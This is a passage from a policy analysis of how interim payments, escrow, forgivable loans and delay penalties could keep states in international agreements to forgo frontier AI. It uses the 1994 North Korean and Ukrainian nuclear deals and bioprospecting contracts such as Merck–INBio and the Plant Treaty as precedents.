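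If the restraining state receives its shares at the start, it doesn't have to rely on the winner's later generosity, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) doubts. But a hostile government can freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The shares may also be in the wrong companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out that the firms that capture the gains from a sudden leap in AI may not exist yet. The paper considers taxing the eventual owners and transferring the proceeds. A fund that keeps buying shares in new companies would partly solve this problem.

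Shares also provide little income early on, because fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. A state that needs money in 2028 would have to sell them, and would then lose its protection against being left behind.

### AI services and existing medicines

AI services could arrive fastest. O'Keefe's list includes them, and Scher and colleagues would offer states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join a general halt. Dennis and colleagues add export loans and lower prices in poorer countries. They note that in January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. At that price, subscriptions for 100,000 health workers would cost $24 million a year. The supplier would spend less, since it would pay only for the computing.

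The benefit of an interim payment depends on what the recipient country already has. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and free versions of many models are already available almost everywhere. Reserved computing capacity on the supplier's own machines is safer for the frontier state than a shipment of chips, because the recipient can't secretly use it to train a forbidden model and the supplier can switch it off in a minute.

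Existing medicines are the closest substitute for the promised drug. Starting in 2027, the restraining state in the tuberculosis example could receive today's treatments for drug-resistant cases. These drugs have completed trials, and UN-backed buyers pay several hundred dollars for a six-month course. At $500 a course, $10 million would treat 20,000 people. A frontier state can stop future shipments, but patients who have already been cured keep the benefit. In the 1990s, North Korea received fuel oil as a similar interim payment while it waited for nuclear reactors.

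Supplying old medicines could also shorten the wait for new ones. Clinics would learn to find patients, test for resistance and follow them through treatment, skills they would also need for the new drug in 2041. But if the country would have bought the old drugs anyway, the shipment only saves the ministry money and is worth no more than cash.

### How large a payment has to be

Suppose restraint costs a state 1 unit at the end of each year for 12 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, these losses have a present value of (1 − 1.05^−12) / 0.05, or 8.9 units. If the state were not promised a drug, it would need interim payments of 1 unit a year to break even.

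Suppose the frontier state also promises a drug for year 12. After allowing for failure and default, the drug's expected value is 9 units on arrival, or 5.0 units today. Interim payments must cover the remaining 3.9 units. There are many ways to pay that sum, but the state receiving the payments must prefer staying to leaving at every date, not only on the day it signs. The table gives the value of the remaining payments and the drug, minus the remaining losses. A negative figure means the recipient state would gain by leaving.

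| Schedule, worth 3.9 units today | Just after signing | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at signing | −3.9 | −1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.43 a year for 12 years | 0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.89 a year for the first 5 years | 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 6.9 in year 12 | 0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

If the state receives all the money at signing, it can keep the money and restart its programme. After about four and a half years, the drug is near enough to arriving that the state will stay in the agreement without any payment. Payments in the first five years therefore cover the period when the temptation to leave is greatest. A single payment in year 12 seems to give the state the strongest reason to stay, but only if the state believes it will be paid. A government that doubts it will get the promised drug has little reason to trust that it will get money due on the same date.

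These figures assume that a state's losses end as soon as it leaves the agreement. But it would first have to rebuild its teams and buy new chips, so over the years a smaller payment would be enough to keep it in. A frontier state that noticed this could try to pay less, which is a good reason to fix the whole payment schedule at signing.

Payments also have to reflect what each state gives up. Finke observes that states' incentives to join an agreement may depend heavily on the gap in capabilities between the leader and the next state. In the earlier example, the option to start a programme later was worth $1.5 billion to a state likely to use it and $60 million to a state unlikely to. Spread over 12 years at 5 per cent, that is about $170 million and $7 million a year. Paying both states the same amount would greatly underpay the first or greatly overpay the second.

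A penalty for leaving reduces the payment needed. In Forethought's plan, countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If leaving meant losing another 3.9 units, the state in the example would stay even after receiving everything at signing. But a bargain that relies on such threats is worth less to the weaker side. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could impose new trade controls just to offer relief from them as a benefit.

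### Why early money can be cheap

Paying cash early can be cheaper for the frontier state than providing a benefit later if the recipient discounts the future more heavily. Suppose the promised benefit is worth 1 unit in year 12 and costs the frontier state 1 unit to provide. If the frontier state discounts at 4 per cent, that cost is 1 / 1.04^12, or 0.62 units, today. If the recipient discounts at 10 per cent, the benefit is worth only 1 / 1.1^12, or 0.32 units, to it today. A cash payment of 0.32 units now would therefore be worth as much to the recipient as the later benefit, at about half the cost to the frontier state. At 0.45 units, both would be clearly better off than with the later benefit.

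The saving disappears if the later benefit is cheap to provide, as medicines often are. Generic makers, for example, plan to sell lenacapavir for a tiny fraction of its US list price. If a licence worth 1 unit to the recipient costs the supplier only 0.3 units in lost profits, its cost today is 0.3 × 0.62, or 0.19. Early cash, at 0.32, would then cost more. With these discount rates, early cash is cheaper only when supplying the drug costs more than about 51 per cent of what it is worth to the recipient.

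A frontier state would therefore do best to pay cash in place of benefits that are expensive to provide, such as finished doses of a complex antibody, and still promise to license drugs that others can copy cheaply. The value of early cash also depends on how the recipient uses it. A government gains if it repays debt that carries 10 per cent interest, but it would have done better to wait for the drug if it leaves the money in a bank at 3 per cent.

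### Keeping both sides in

The restraining state may leave the agreement if it receives the money too early, and may never sign if the money comes too late. Paying in instalments limits how much either side can lose. With quarterly payments, the state in the example would receive about 0.11 units at a time, so neither side could gain much by cheating just before or after a payment.

Each instalment could depend on an inspection. Scher and colleagues' draft already puts large clusters of chips in declared facilities, so inspectors could certify every quarter that nobody had used those facilities for a forbidden training run. They might still miss a secret run. Suppose a state loses 1 unit a year through restraint, a hidden programme would let it avoid that whole loss, and inspectors have an even chance of finding the programme in any year. The state must then stand to lose at least 2 units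 if caught, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. A state that barely gains from the agreement has much less than that to lose, so payments that just cover its losses from restraint won't deter secret cheating.

#### Escrow

Escrow can provide that larger stake. At signing, the frontier state deposits the money with a neutral party, which releases it in instalments as inspectors approve them. A deposit of about 4.1 units, earning 4 per cent interest, would fund payments of 0.43 units a year for 12 years. The restraining state can see that the money exists but can't take it all and leave. To deter secret cheating, the frontier state could add a bonus of a few units that the restraining state receives only after years of clean inspections. Scher and colleagues raise a related option: states keep assets in third countries and forfeit them if they leave the agreement.

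The deposit also helps with a problem in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader stops paying once the follower is too far behind to threaten it. By then, the leader would no longer control the money.

The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations and little trust. About $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Algeria released the money once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. The same settlement required Iran to keep at least $500 million in another account to pay American companies' claims. Iran stopped topping up that account in the 1990s, and a tribunal later found Iran in breach. Because the money already on deposit was much more reliable than the duty to add more, an AI agreement should collect as much as possible at signing.

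Escrow is less useful if the two sides disagree about who broke the agreement. If the restraining state gets the balance when the frontier state defaults, and the frontier state gets it back when the restraining state leaves, each has a reason to accuse the other. The neutral party needs simple tests it can apply without judging anyone's intentions, such as whether a drug company filed its application by an agreed date.

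#### Repayment and late delivery

Some states need a large sum up front, perhaps to build laboratories or retrain engineers. The agreement could require them to repay it if they leave, but a government may already have spent the money, and foreign courts find it hard to seize a state's property.

A loan that the lender gradually forgives would work better. Suppose the restraining state borrows 3.9 units at signing, and the lender cancels one twelfth after each year of restraint. After one year, the state would gain 3.0 units by leaving but would have to repay 3.5, so it stays. After three years, it would gain 1.3 and have to repay 2.9. The World Bank would be a suitable lender, because governments seldom default on it for fear of losing access to new loans. The arrangement is weakest on the day of signing, when the gain from leaving equals the debt. Charging interest on the unforgiven part,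 or holding back some of the money for a year, would fix this.

Payments can also rise if a discovery is late. Suppose the drug in the example, worth 9 units, reaches the restraining state in year 13 instead of year 12. The state loses a year's return on 9 units, which is 0.45 units, and 1 unit from the extra year of restraint. A payment of 1.45 units for each year of delay would cover both losses.

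That clause gives the frontier state a reason to pay for trial sites early, but also to rush a weak drug through a lenient regulator. The payments should therefore continue until a strict regulator has approved the drug. The restraining state could collect more by delaying its decision on the application, so time after the company files a complete application there should not count toward the payments.

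If every drug candidate fails, the wait for a drug will never end, so the agreement needs an alternative for that case, such as an end to restraint or a payment of 1 unit a year for as long as restraint continues. Without one, the restraining state will want to leave when it learns of the failure, however much it received in the early years.

### What drug companies pay in advance

Drug companies face the same delay when they license a promising compound. The buyer usually makes an upfront payment at signing, then milestone payments when the compound enters a trial, wins approval or reaches a sales target, and may also pay royalties. The deal value reported in headlines is the upfront payment plus all possible milestone payments, but most compounds fail before they earn more than a few of the milestone payments.

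Singh reports that AI drug-discovery partnerships announced in 2025 had a combined headline value of more than $15 billion. Several exceeded $5 billion each but had upfront payments of only 2 per cent. He doesn't name them, but AstraZeneca's agreement of June 2025 with the Chinese company CSPC fits the description. AstraZeneca agreed to pay $110 million upfront (2.1 per cent of the potential total), up to $1.62 billion for development milestones and up to $3.6 billion for sales milestones.

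Singh attributes the low upfront share to caution about whether AI can deliver clinical success, but ordinary delay and risk could also explain it. Suppose a compound that hasn't entered human trials has a 5 per cent chance of approval, and the buyer pays 2 per cent of the headline value upfront and the other 98 per cent only on approval, 12 years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the later payment is worth about 1.6 per cent of the headline value today (98 × 0.05 × 0.32). The upfront payment is then more than half of the present value the seller can expect to receive. Real contracts pay some milestones earlier, which makes this share smaller, but it would still be far above 2 per cent.

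A frontier state could misuse the 2 per cent figure to argue for small interim payments. If the promised drug has a headline value of $5 billion, 2 per cent is $100 million, which may not cover what restraint costs. The right payment depends on that cost, which a drug's headline value doesn't measure.

Insilico, which developed rentosertib, shows how slowly the headline value of contracts turns into income. City News Service reports that the company's 2026 transactions had a potential value of $7.3 billion by September, including up to $600 million from Takeda. In the first half of the year, Insilico earned $103 million from drug discovery and its own pipeline, mostly from licensing and milestone payments. That is a small fraction of the potential value, though the two figures don't give an exact ratio because some of the income came from older contracts and some of the new contracts came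 later.

Milestone payments suit a drug developer better than a restraining state. They reward the developer for progress and stop if the compound fails. The restraining state does none of the laboratory work. Under a milestone scheme, its income would rise when the drug was going well and it already had good reason to stay in the agreement, then stop when the drug failed and it had the least reason to stay. Payments that rise with delay would instead give the state more money when the benefits are late and its reason to stay is weaker.

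The reversion clause is a more useful feature of these licences. When a buyer drops a compound, the rights to it often return to the seller, who can offer them to another buyer. A benefit-sharing agreement could likewise release the restraining state from its promise if the frontier state's companies stopped working on the listed diseases. But the restraining state would regain only the right to start a programme, and would have lost years of experience.

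### Objections to interim payments

Donor countries may refuse to pay. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Since then, the United States has closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain is reducing aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to spend more on defence. Voters who dislike paying for clinics abroad may object even more to paying foreign governments to forgo frontier AI. O'Keefe adds that even arms control bodies have had persistent funding problems.

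The money need not come from aid budgets. If 1 unit is $100 million, paying 20 states 0.43 units each a year would cost about $870 million annually. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading developer could spend $1 billion on computing for a single training run by 2027. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists ways to fund claims on AI profits across borders, including royalties, internationally governed funds and taxes withheld in the countries where the income arises. A legislature can repeal a tax as easily as it can cut aid, so this argument is convincing only if a good part of the money goes into escrow at the start. That would require several billion dollars at once, which would be harder to raise than $870 million a year.

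Some forms of payment carry a more serious risk of dependence than others. A hospital that builds its records and diagnosis around a foreign AI service can't easily do without it, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the supplier could then threaten to cut access unless the country adopts certain policies. Wiaterek and Snoeij stress that the rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. Restraint deepens this dependence because the state has promised not to build its own replacement.

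A restraining state can reduce this risk by asking for benefits that last. It could take models that it can run on its own computers, even if the models are a few years old, and spend any cash payments on debt repayment or buildings instead of salaries. It could also insist on a year's notice before any service ends. Existing medicines can create dependence too. In January 2025 the United States paused almost all its foreign aid, and HIV clinics in several African countries closed or cut services within weeks. A six-month reserve of medicines would have given them time to find other suppliers.

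Finally, cash payments may end up replacing the discoveries they were meant to precede. After paying for ten years, a frontier state could claim it had done its part and let the tuberculosis programme lapse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that providing technology has advantages over transferring money, especially as foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions. They point to phones, which have helped people in low-income countries earn a living, share information and deal with emergencies.

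An agreement can state that interim payments don't count towards the duty to supply medicines, except for openly labelled advances. Payments that rise with delay would also make it costly to let the programme lapse. But both governments might later agree to replace the drug with more cash. If the recipient discounts at 10 per cent and the drug is expensive to supply, both would consider this a good deal. The patients of 2041 would have no say, and a finance ministry could spend the money on something else. The drafters could protect them by requiring the health ministry's consent to any exchange, or by letting the recipient trade away only part of its right to the drug.

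## Payments before the main benefit: North Korea and Ukraine in 1994

In 1994 the United States helped arrange two nuclear bargains with different timetables. North Korea froze its nuclear programme immediately in exchange for power stations due nine years later, and received fuel oil while it waited. Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia and received reactor fuel over the same months. The Ukrainian exchange finished on schedule in 1996, but the North Korean one broke down in 2002, when work on the power stations had barely begun.

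### North Korea's freeze

North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. The agreement required it to stop all work on them within a month and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the freeze. North Korea could keep the frozen plants until the new reactors it had been promised were ready, so it remained able to restart them.

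The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil each year to replace the energy it was giving up. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, though Congress controlled the money. A new consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), took on the job. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor work, and the United States paid for most of the oil.

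| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | The two governments sign, and the freeze follows within a month |
| March 1995 | The United States, South Korea and Japan found KEDO |
| December 1999 | KEDO signs the main reactor contract |
| September 2001 | Excavation for the reactor buildings begins |
| August 2002 | Builders pour the first concrete |
| October 2002 | US officials accuse North Korea of secretly enriching uranium |
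| November 2002 | The last oil shipment arrives |
| December 2002 | North Korea expels the inspectors |
| January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| December 2003 | KEDO suspends work on the reactors |
| May 2006 | KEDO ends the project |
| October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device |

### The oil came late, but it came

The United States had agreed that North Korea would receive 150,000 tonnes of oil in the first year and 500,000 in every year after that, a total of 3.15 million tonnes by October 2001. KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002) puts deliveries at about 3.10 million tonnes by the end of 2001, and the remaining 45,665 tonnes arrived in February 2002. North Korea therefore received all the oil due by October 2001, but often late. The quotas for 2000 and 2001 were each about four months late. According to the Arms Control Association's *'Canning,'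 Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea*, the 1997 quota was two months late, partly because North Korea had poor facilities for unloading and storing oil.

Oil shipments were irregular mainly because KEDO was short of money. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones, 1999), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that KEDO could not always pay for shipments in the first three years. It owed a fixed quantity of oil but depended on voluntary cash contributions, so it ran short when prices rose. The oil cost about $117 a tonne on average up to July 1999. In 2001 KEDO paid $162, including freight, and it carried $34 million of unpaid oil bills into 2002. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652* records that in 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and North Korea was accusing the United States of breaking its core commitments.

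The oil was a substantial benefit to North Korea. A consultant to KEDO estimated that 500,000 tonnes met 45 per cent of the country's yearly need for heavy fuel oil, and VOA reported that KEDO supplied up to 15 per cent of its electricity. At 2001 prices, a full year's supply cost about $81 million. Meters measured how much oil the power plants burned, but often broke down because the local power supply was unstable. US officials thought North Korea might have used about 5 per cent of the oil for unauthorised purposes.

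### The reactors fell years behind

KEDO had no main construction contract, with a base value of $4.18 billion (KEDO, *LWR Turnkey Contract*), until more than five years after the freeze began. By then members had earmarked only $54 million for the reactors, according to *KEDO funding*, a table compiled from the consortium's 2005 annual report. That is about 1 per cent of the project's cost, which the Southeast Missourian's *U.S., partners agree to end North Korean light-water reactor project* reports as $4.6 billion.

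Financing and disputes with North Korea held up the project more than technology did, since a South Korean power station of the same model already existed when KEDO signed. KEDO's members had to agree on who would pay, and the contract could not take effect until South Korean and Japanese state banks had agreed to lend the money. In April 2000, North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over their contract terms. The builders brought in about 430 people from Uzbekistan, who first needed housing.

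By 2002 the first reactor was due in 2008, five years late. Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed* reported that this date was also at risk unless the IAEA could begin checking North Korea's declared nuclear material that year. The Congressional Research Service (2002) expected completion well after 2010. Delivery in 2008 would have meant a 14-year wait, as in the tuberculosis example. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the delay from 2003 to 2008 would have reduced the reactors' present value by 38 per cent.

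The oil was also, in effect, a penalty for lateness, because KEDO had to keep supplying it until the first reactor worked. But the penalty was too small to make anyone hurry. At 5 per cent interest, putting off $4.6 billion of spending for a year saves about $219 million, far more than the $81 million for another year of oil. The penalty also fell mainly on the United States, whereas avoiding it would have required South Korea and Japan to spend faster on the reactors. An AI agreement that increases payments when a drug is late would need to make whoever controls the pace of development pay the increase.

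### How it ended

In October 2002 a US envoy told North Korean officials that Washington knew about their secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The following month, KEDO's board stopped the oil deliveries. KEDO records that North Korea then expelled the inspectors and resumed operations at Yongbyon.

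Work on the reactors continued for another year. Members put $355 million into them in 2003, more than in either of the previous two years, although by then North Korea was getting no oil and had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 2004, members had provided about $1.56 billion for the reactors, plus $231 million in interest. They had also earmarked about $395 million for oil from 1995 to 2002. The reactors were roughly a third complete and never produced electricity.

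KEDO blamed North Korea for failing to take steps that their supply agreement required. North Korea blamed the United States and demanded compensation for its political and economic losses, according to ATOMICA (2005), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. South Korea and Japan wrote off what they had spent, as Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal* reports.

### Cheating, lateness or politics

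The case that North Korea wrecked the bargain rests on its uranium enrichment programme. Joel Wit coordinated the agreement's implementation at the US State Department from 1995 to 2000. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes him as saying that "we did know about the DPRK cheating" on enrichment from 1998. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 enrichment centrifuges. The freeze applied only to the plutonium plants, but the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

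The programme's progress by 2002 is less certain. In 2007 a US intelligence official told the Senate that analysts were highly confident North Korea had bought enrichment equipment, but only moderately confident that the programme still existed.

North Korea's defenders argue that delays in the promised benefits gave it a reason to cheat. In 1998, when Wit dates the cheating, oil deliveries were behind schedule and KEDO had no main reactor contract. North Korea could already see that it would not have a reactor by 2003, so it had reason to prepare an alternative. But a government that never meant to give up nuclear weapons would also have started a secret programme, and North Korea would have had to begin some of the purchasing earlier. Evidence that it was seeking centrifuges before the delays became obvious would seriously weaken the defenders' argument, but the known dates are too vague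 to settle the matter.

Critics of the United States argue that it never gave the agreement enough support. Republicans, many of whom opposed it, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Clinton had not submitted it as a treaty, so his successor could treat it as another administration's policy. In January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", and North Korea postponed a meeting on the reactor schedule in response. But the United States kept paying. Its yearly contributions to KEDO rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $65 million in 1999, and the full oil quotas for the years up to 2001 eventually arrived. Weak political support in the United States explains the late oil deliveries better than it explains the delays in building the reactors, which other countries were supposed to finance.

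Brookings (2006) also describes South Korea struggling to save the project as American and Japanese support dwindled. Quinones (2006), in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, blames growing mistrust between North Korea and both the United States and Japan. This explanation fits the evidence well, because each side's lapses gave the other a reason to hedge. It also implies that the long wait was part of the cause, since both sides had eight years to accumulate grievances while waiting for what they most wanted.

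### What eight years of oil bought

Yongbyon produced no new plutonium from 1994 to 2002. American technicians sealed the spent fuel from the small reactor in canisters, and inspectors lived nearby to monitor the fuel. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that the two larger reactors, if finished, could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs. Those reactors decayed so badly over eight idle years that North Korea never completed them.

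The small reactor, by contrast, was running again within about two months of the inspectors' departure, and North Korea soon said it had extracted plutonium from the stored fuel. A state that restrains itself can therefore permanently lose some of its capacity and still keep enough to threaten its partner. The freeze benefited the United States, but it never stopped enrichment, so the oil bought only part of the restraint Washington thought it was paying for.

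Analysts still disagree about whether the United States should have kept sending oil after it found the enrichment programme. Further shipments would have rewarded a breach and might have encouraged others. Stopping them removed North Korea's main reason to leave Yongbyon frozen, and Yongbyon was the quicker route to a bomb. Restarting it would have been a harder decision for North Korea if it had had more to lose. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a nearly finished reactor would have been effective leverage, because Kim Jong Il could have seen it from his train instead of hearing more promises. That argument remains a guess, because North Korea never had to choose between a working power station and its weapons.

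### Ukraine's warheads and Russia's fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. They contained highly enriched uranium, which Russia could dilute into fuel for power stations. Ukraine was willing to give up the warheads but wanted to be paid for the uranium.

In September 1993, the Russian and Ukrainian presidents announced that all the weapons would go to Russia within two years of ratification by Ukraine's parliament. This first deal collapsed almost at once amid complaints in Kyiv that Ukraine had given up too much for too little. The United States then joined the talks. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Ukraine, describes how the three governments broke the exchange into small steps.

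The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), signed by Presidents Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin, called for "simultaneous actions". Within ten months, Russia would send Ukraine fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The remaining warheads and fuel would follow in the same way.

The fuel and the uranium in the warheads look roughly equal in value. Under a separate contract to sell weapons uranium to the United States, Russia turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into about 14,400 tonnes of fuel-grade material. At that ratio, making 100 tonnes of fuel-grade uranium takes about 3.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or about 17 kilograms for each of 200 warheads. That is a plausible amount per warhead, although weapon designs are secret.

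Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash and had to make and ship the fuel before it earned anything. The United States therefore advanced it $60 million and deducted the sum from its later payments for Russian uranium. The advance cost the United States little more than the interest. This early money went to the supplier so that the main benefit could start sooner, whereas in the North Korean case it went to the state waiting for the main benefit. A fund that paid for tuberculosis trials at the start of an AI agreement would also help the main benefit start sooner.

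#### The record of delivery

Russia and Ukraine agreed on monthly schedules in February 1994. The first 60 warheads left in March, and the fuel began to arrive in April, after Ukraine complained that Russia was slow. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the warheads, which assured them that Russia would not reuse the weapons. The last two trains left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

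Ukraine sent an average of about 70 warheads a month, less than 4 per cent of the total. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped the trains after a small loss. The exchange continued through quarrels over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and through the July 1994 election, in which Leonid Kuchma defeated Kravchuk.

The published statement did not include the deadline. Kravchuk feared parliament's reaction, so he gave the date in a private letter to the other two presidents. The secrecy helped him sign, but it also meant that parliament could not hold anyone to the timetable.

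Ukraine had a harder time getting paid for the warheads it had already handed over. Russia had removed about 2,500 smaller, tactical warheads by mid-1992, before anyone had agreed on compensation. Ukraine had to bargain for it afterwards, and in 1994 Russia agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, which Russia might never have collected. A dispute over the write-off threatened to stop the last trains carrying warheads to Russia in May 1996. Ukraine could still press its claim only because it had some strategic warheads left.

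### The assurances that failed

Ukraine also wanted protection after the warheads were gone. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain committed to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it. US officials refused to offer a treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent. They also insisted on the word "assurances", since "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the Americans stated their interpretation for the negotiating record. Many Ukrainians nevertheless understood the document as a guarantee, and the Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* introduces it as one.

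In January 2014 Ukraine marked the twentieth anniversary of its decision with a statement to the UN (United Nations, *Letter dated 15 January 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Ukraine*, 2014). Six weeks later, Russian troops took control of Crimea. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia did not attend. President Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had made no such commitments. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

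The United States and Britain responded by imposing sanctions on Russia and, later, sending Ukraine large supplies of weapons. The memorandum did not oblige them to fight. It required them to seek help for Ukraine only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, and then only through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should keep its weapons because no promise would hold Russia back. The invasion makes his warning look prescient, but Ukraine might not have been able to follow his advice. Pifer notes that many of the warheads and missiles were near the end of their service lives, that Ukraine could hardly have afforded to replace them, and that keeping them could have isolated it internationally. The weapons were losing value, which made 1994 a good time to trade them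 away.

### What an AI agreement could copy

| | North Korea | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| What it gave up | Work at its plutonium plants, within a month | About 1,900 warheads, over 27 months |
| Main benefit | Two reactors, due after nine years | Reactor fuel, over the same months |
| State of that benefit at signing | A design with no finance | Uranium that already existed |
| Early money | Oil for the state that was waiting | An advance for the supplier |
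| Result | No reactor | Warheads and fuel delivered on time |

The two deals differed in more than timing. Ukraine wanted closer ties with the West and had little use for the warheads, while North Korea and the United States were still formally at war, so Ukraine's bargain might have worked even with a looser schedule. But Russia and Ukraine also distrusted each other, and their quarrels did not stop the trains carrying warheads to Russia. The dispute over the tactical warheads suggests that the schedule helped, because the same two governments had much more trouble when one side had delivered first.

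The two sides of an AI agreement could trade in matching instalments wherever both have something to hand over now. A restraining state with 10,000 AI chips could give up 400 a month and receive cash or existing tuberculosis drugs in return each time. The exchange would take 25 months, and neither side would risk more than one instalment at a time.

A schedule of yearly deliveries could not include the new drug, because no company can promise to deliver part of a discovery each year. Russia knew in 1994 how much fuel it could make and when, because the uranium was already in the warheads. The North Korean reactors were a much safer promise than a medicine, because engineers had a proven design, but construction still fell at least five years behind. The frontier state could instead commit to monthly spending on trials, but the restraining state would then be holding back in exchange for trials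 that might produce no drug.

Giving up chips is also only the beginning of restraint, as shipping the warheads was for Ukraine. Ukraine then had to remain without nuclear weapons indefinitely, with only the assurances in return. A state that gave up frontier AI would be in the same position from the day it handed over its last chip until the drug arrived, unless payments continued throughout the wait.

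## Plants and pathogens: sharing now for benefits from later research

In 1994 engineers already knew how to build the reactors promised to North Korea and make the fuel promised to Ukraine. A promise of a medicine that nobody has found yet is less certain. Agreements over plants and viruses are more like that promise, because one side hands over seeds, extracts or virus samples at once and the other promises a share of whatever its researchers later make from them, which may be nothing.

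Many of these agreements draw on the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, which recognises each country's right to decide who may use its genetic resources. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) explains that developing countries wanted this control because foreign companies were making profitable products from their species without sharing the gains.

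A country loses little by sending seeds abroad, whereas a state that gives up frontier AI may incur losses every year. These agreements are therefore better evidence of whether late benefits arrive than of how large interim payments have to be.

### Merck and INBio

The best-known early contract came a year before governments signed the Convention. In September 1991 Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a non-profit founded in 1989, announced that it would supply the American drug company Merck with extracts from wild plants, insects and microorganisms to test for useful effects. BioWorld reported that Merck would pay $1 million over two years and provide training, equipment and royalties on any resulting product. Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth* puts the two-year budget at $1.14 million.

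Drug companies use the same combination of early cash and later royalties when they license a compound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Companies Turn to Nature for New Medicines*, conservationists valued the upfront money because Costa Rica might otherwise have waited 20 years for a product to earn anything.

INBio and Merck kept the royalty rate confidential, but invented figures can show how little the promise of royalties may be worth at signing. If INBio had a 1 in 20 chance of receiving 2 per cent of a drug's sales, and those sales were $500 million a year for ten years, starting 20 years after the contract, the expected royalties would have a present value of about $1.5 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent and $0.5 million at 10 per cent. An institute that needed money urgently could reasonably care more about Merck's first $1 million than about the royalties.

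Merck and INBio renewed the agreement on similar terms in 1994, 1996 and 1998, according to Lesser and Krattiger's handbook chapter on valuing such contracts. No medicine from the partnership is known to have reached the market, and Merck is not known to have paid any royalties. INBio later ran into financial trouble, and by 2015 it was handing its collections to the Costa Rican state.

According to the advocacy group Third World Network, INBio hoped to establish a model in which small upfront fees would lead to larger royalties that could pay for protected areas and research on species. INBio received the fees but not the larger sums. Even so, Costa Rica kept the training and equipment, and the short contract terms protected both sides, since Merck could stop paying if the samples proved useless and INBio could stop collecting samples if Merck stopped paying. A restraining state could ask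 for similarly short terms, but it would find resuming frontier AI development harder than INBio would find selling its next extracts to another company.

Lesser and Krattiger also think interest in such contracts is low partly because providers price their samples as if each might lead to a blockbuster drug. This can ruin a deal with a company that only wants an industrial product with a much smaller market. A restraining state that valued every AI-enabled discovery as highly as a best-selling medicine could likewise turn down a fair offer.

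### The Plant Treaty

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, replaced separate negotiations with a common pool. Governments adopted it in 2001 and it came into force in 2004, according to FAO's *International Treaty marks 22 years of advancing global cooperation on crop diversity* (2026). Members make seeds and other material from 64 food and forage crops available to breeders anywhere. Anyone who takes material from the pool must accept a standard contract.

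Under that contract, a breeder who sells a new variety must either pay 1.1 per cent into a benefit-sharing fund or leave the variety freely available to others for research and breeding, in which case payment is voluntary, according to IP-Watch's *FAO plant treaty to operationalise benefit sharing fund* (2009). IP-Watch describes the 1.1 per cent as a share of profit, but it applies to sales after a 30 per cent deduction, which makes it 0.77 per cent of sales.

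#### Fourteen years to the first royalty

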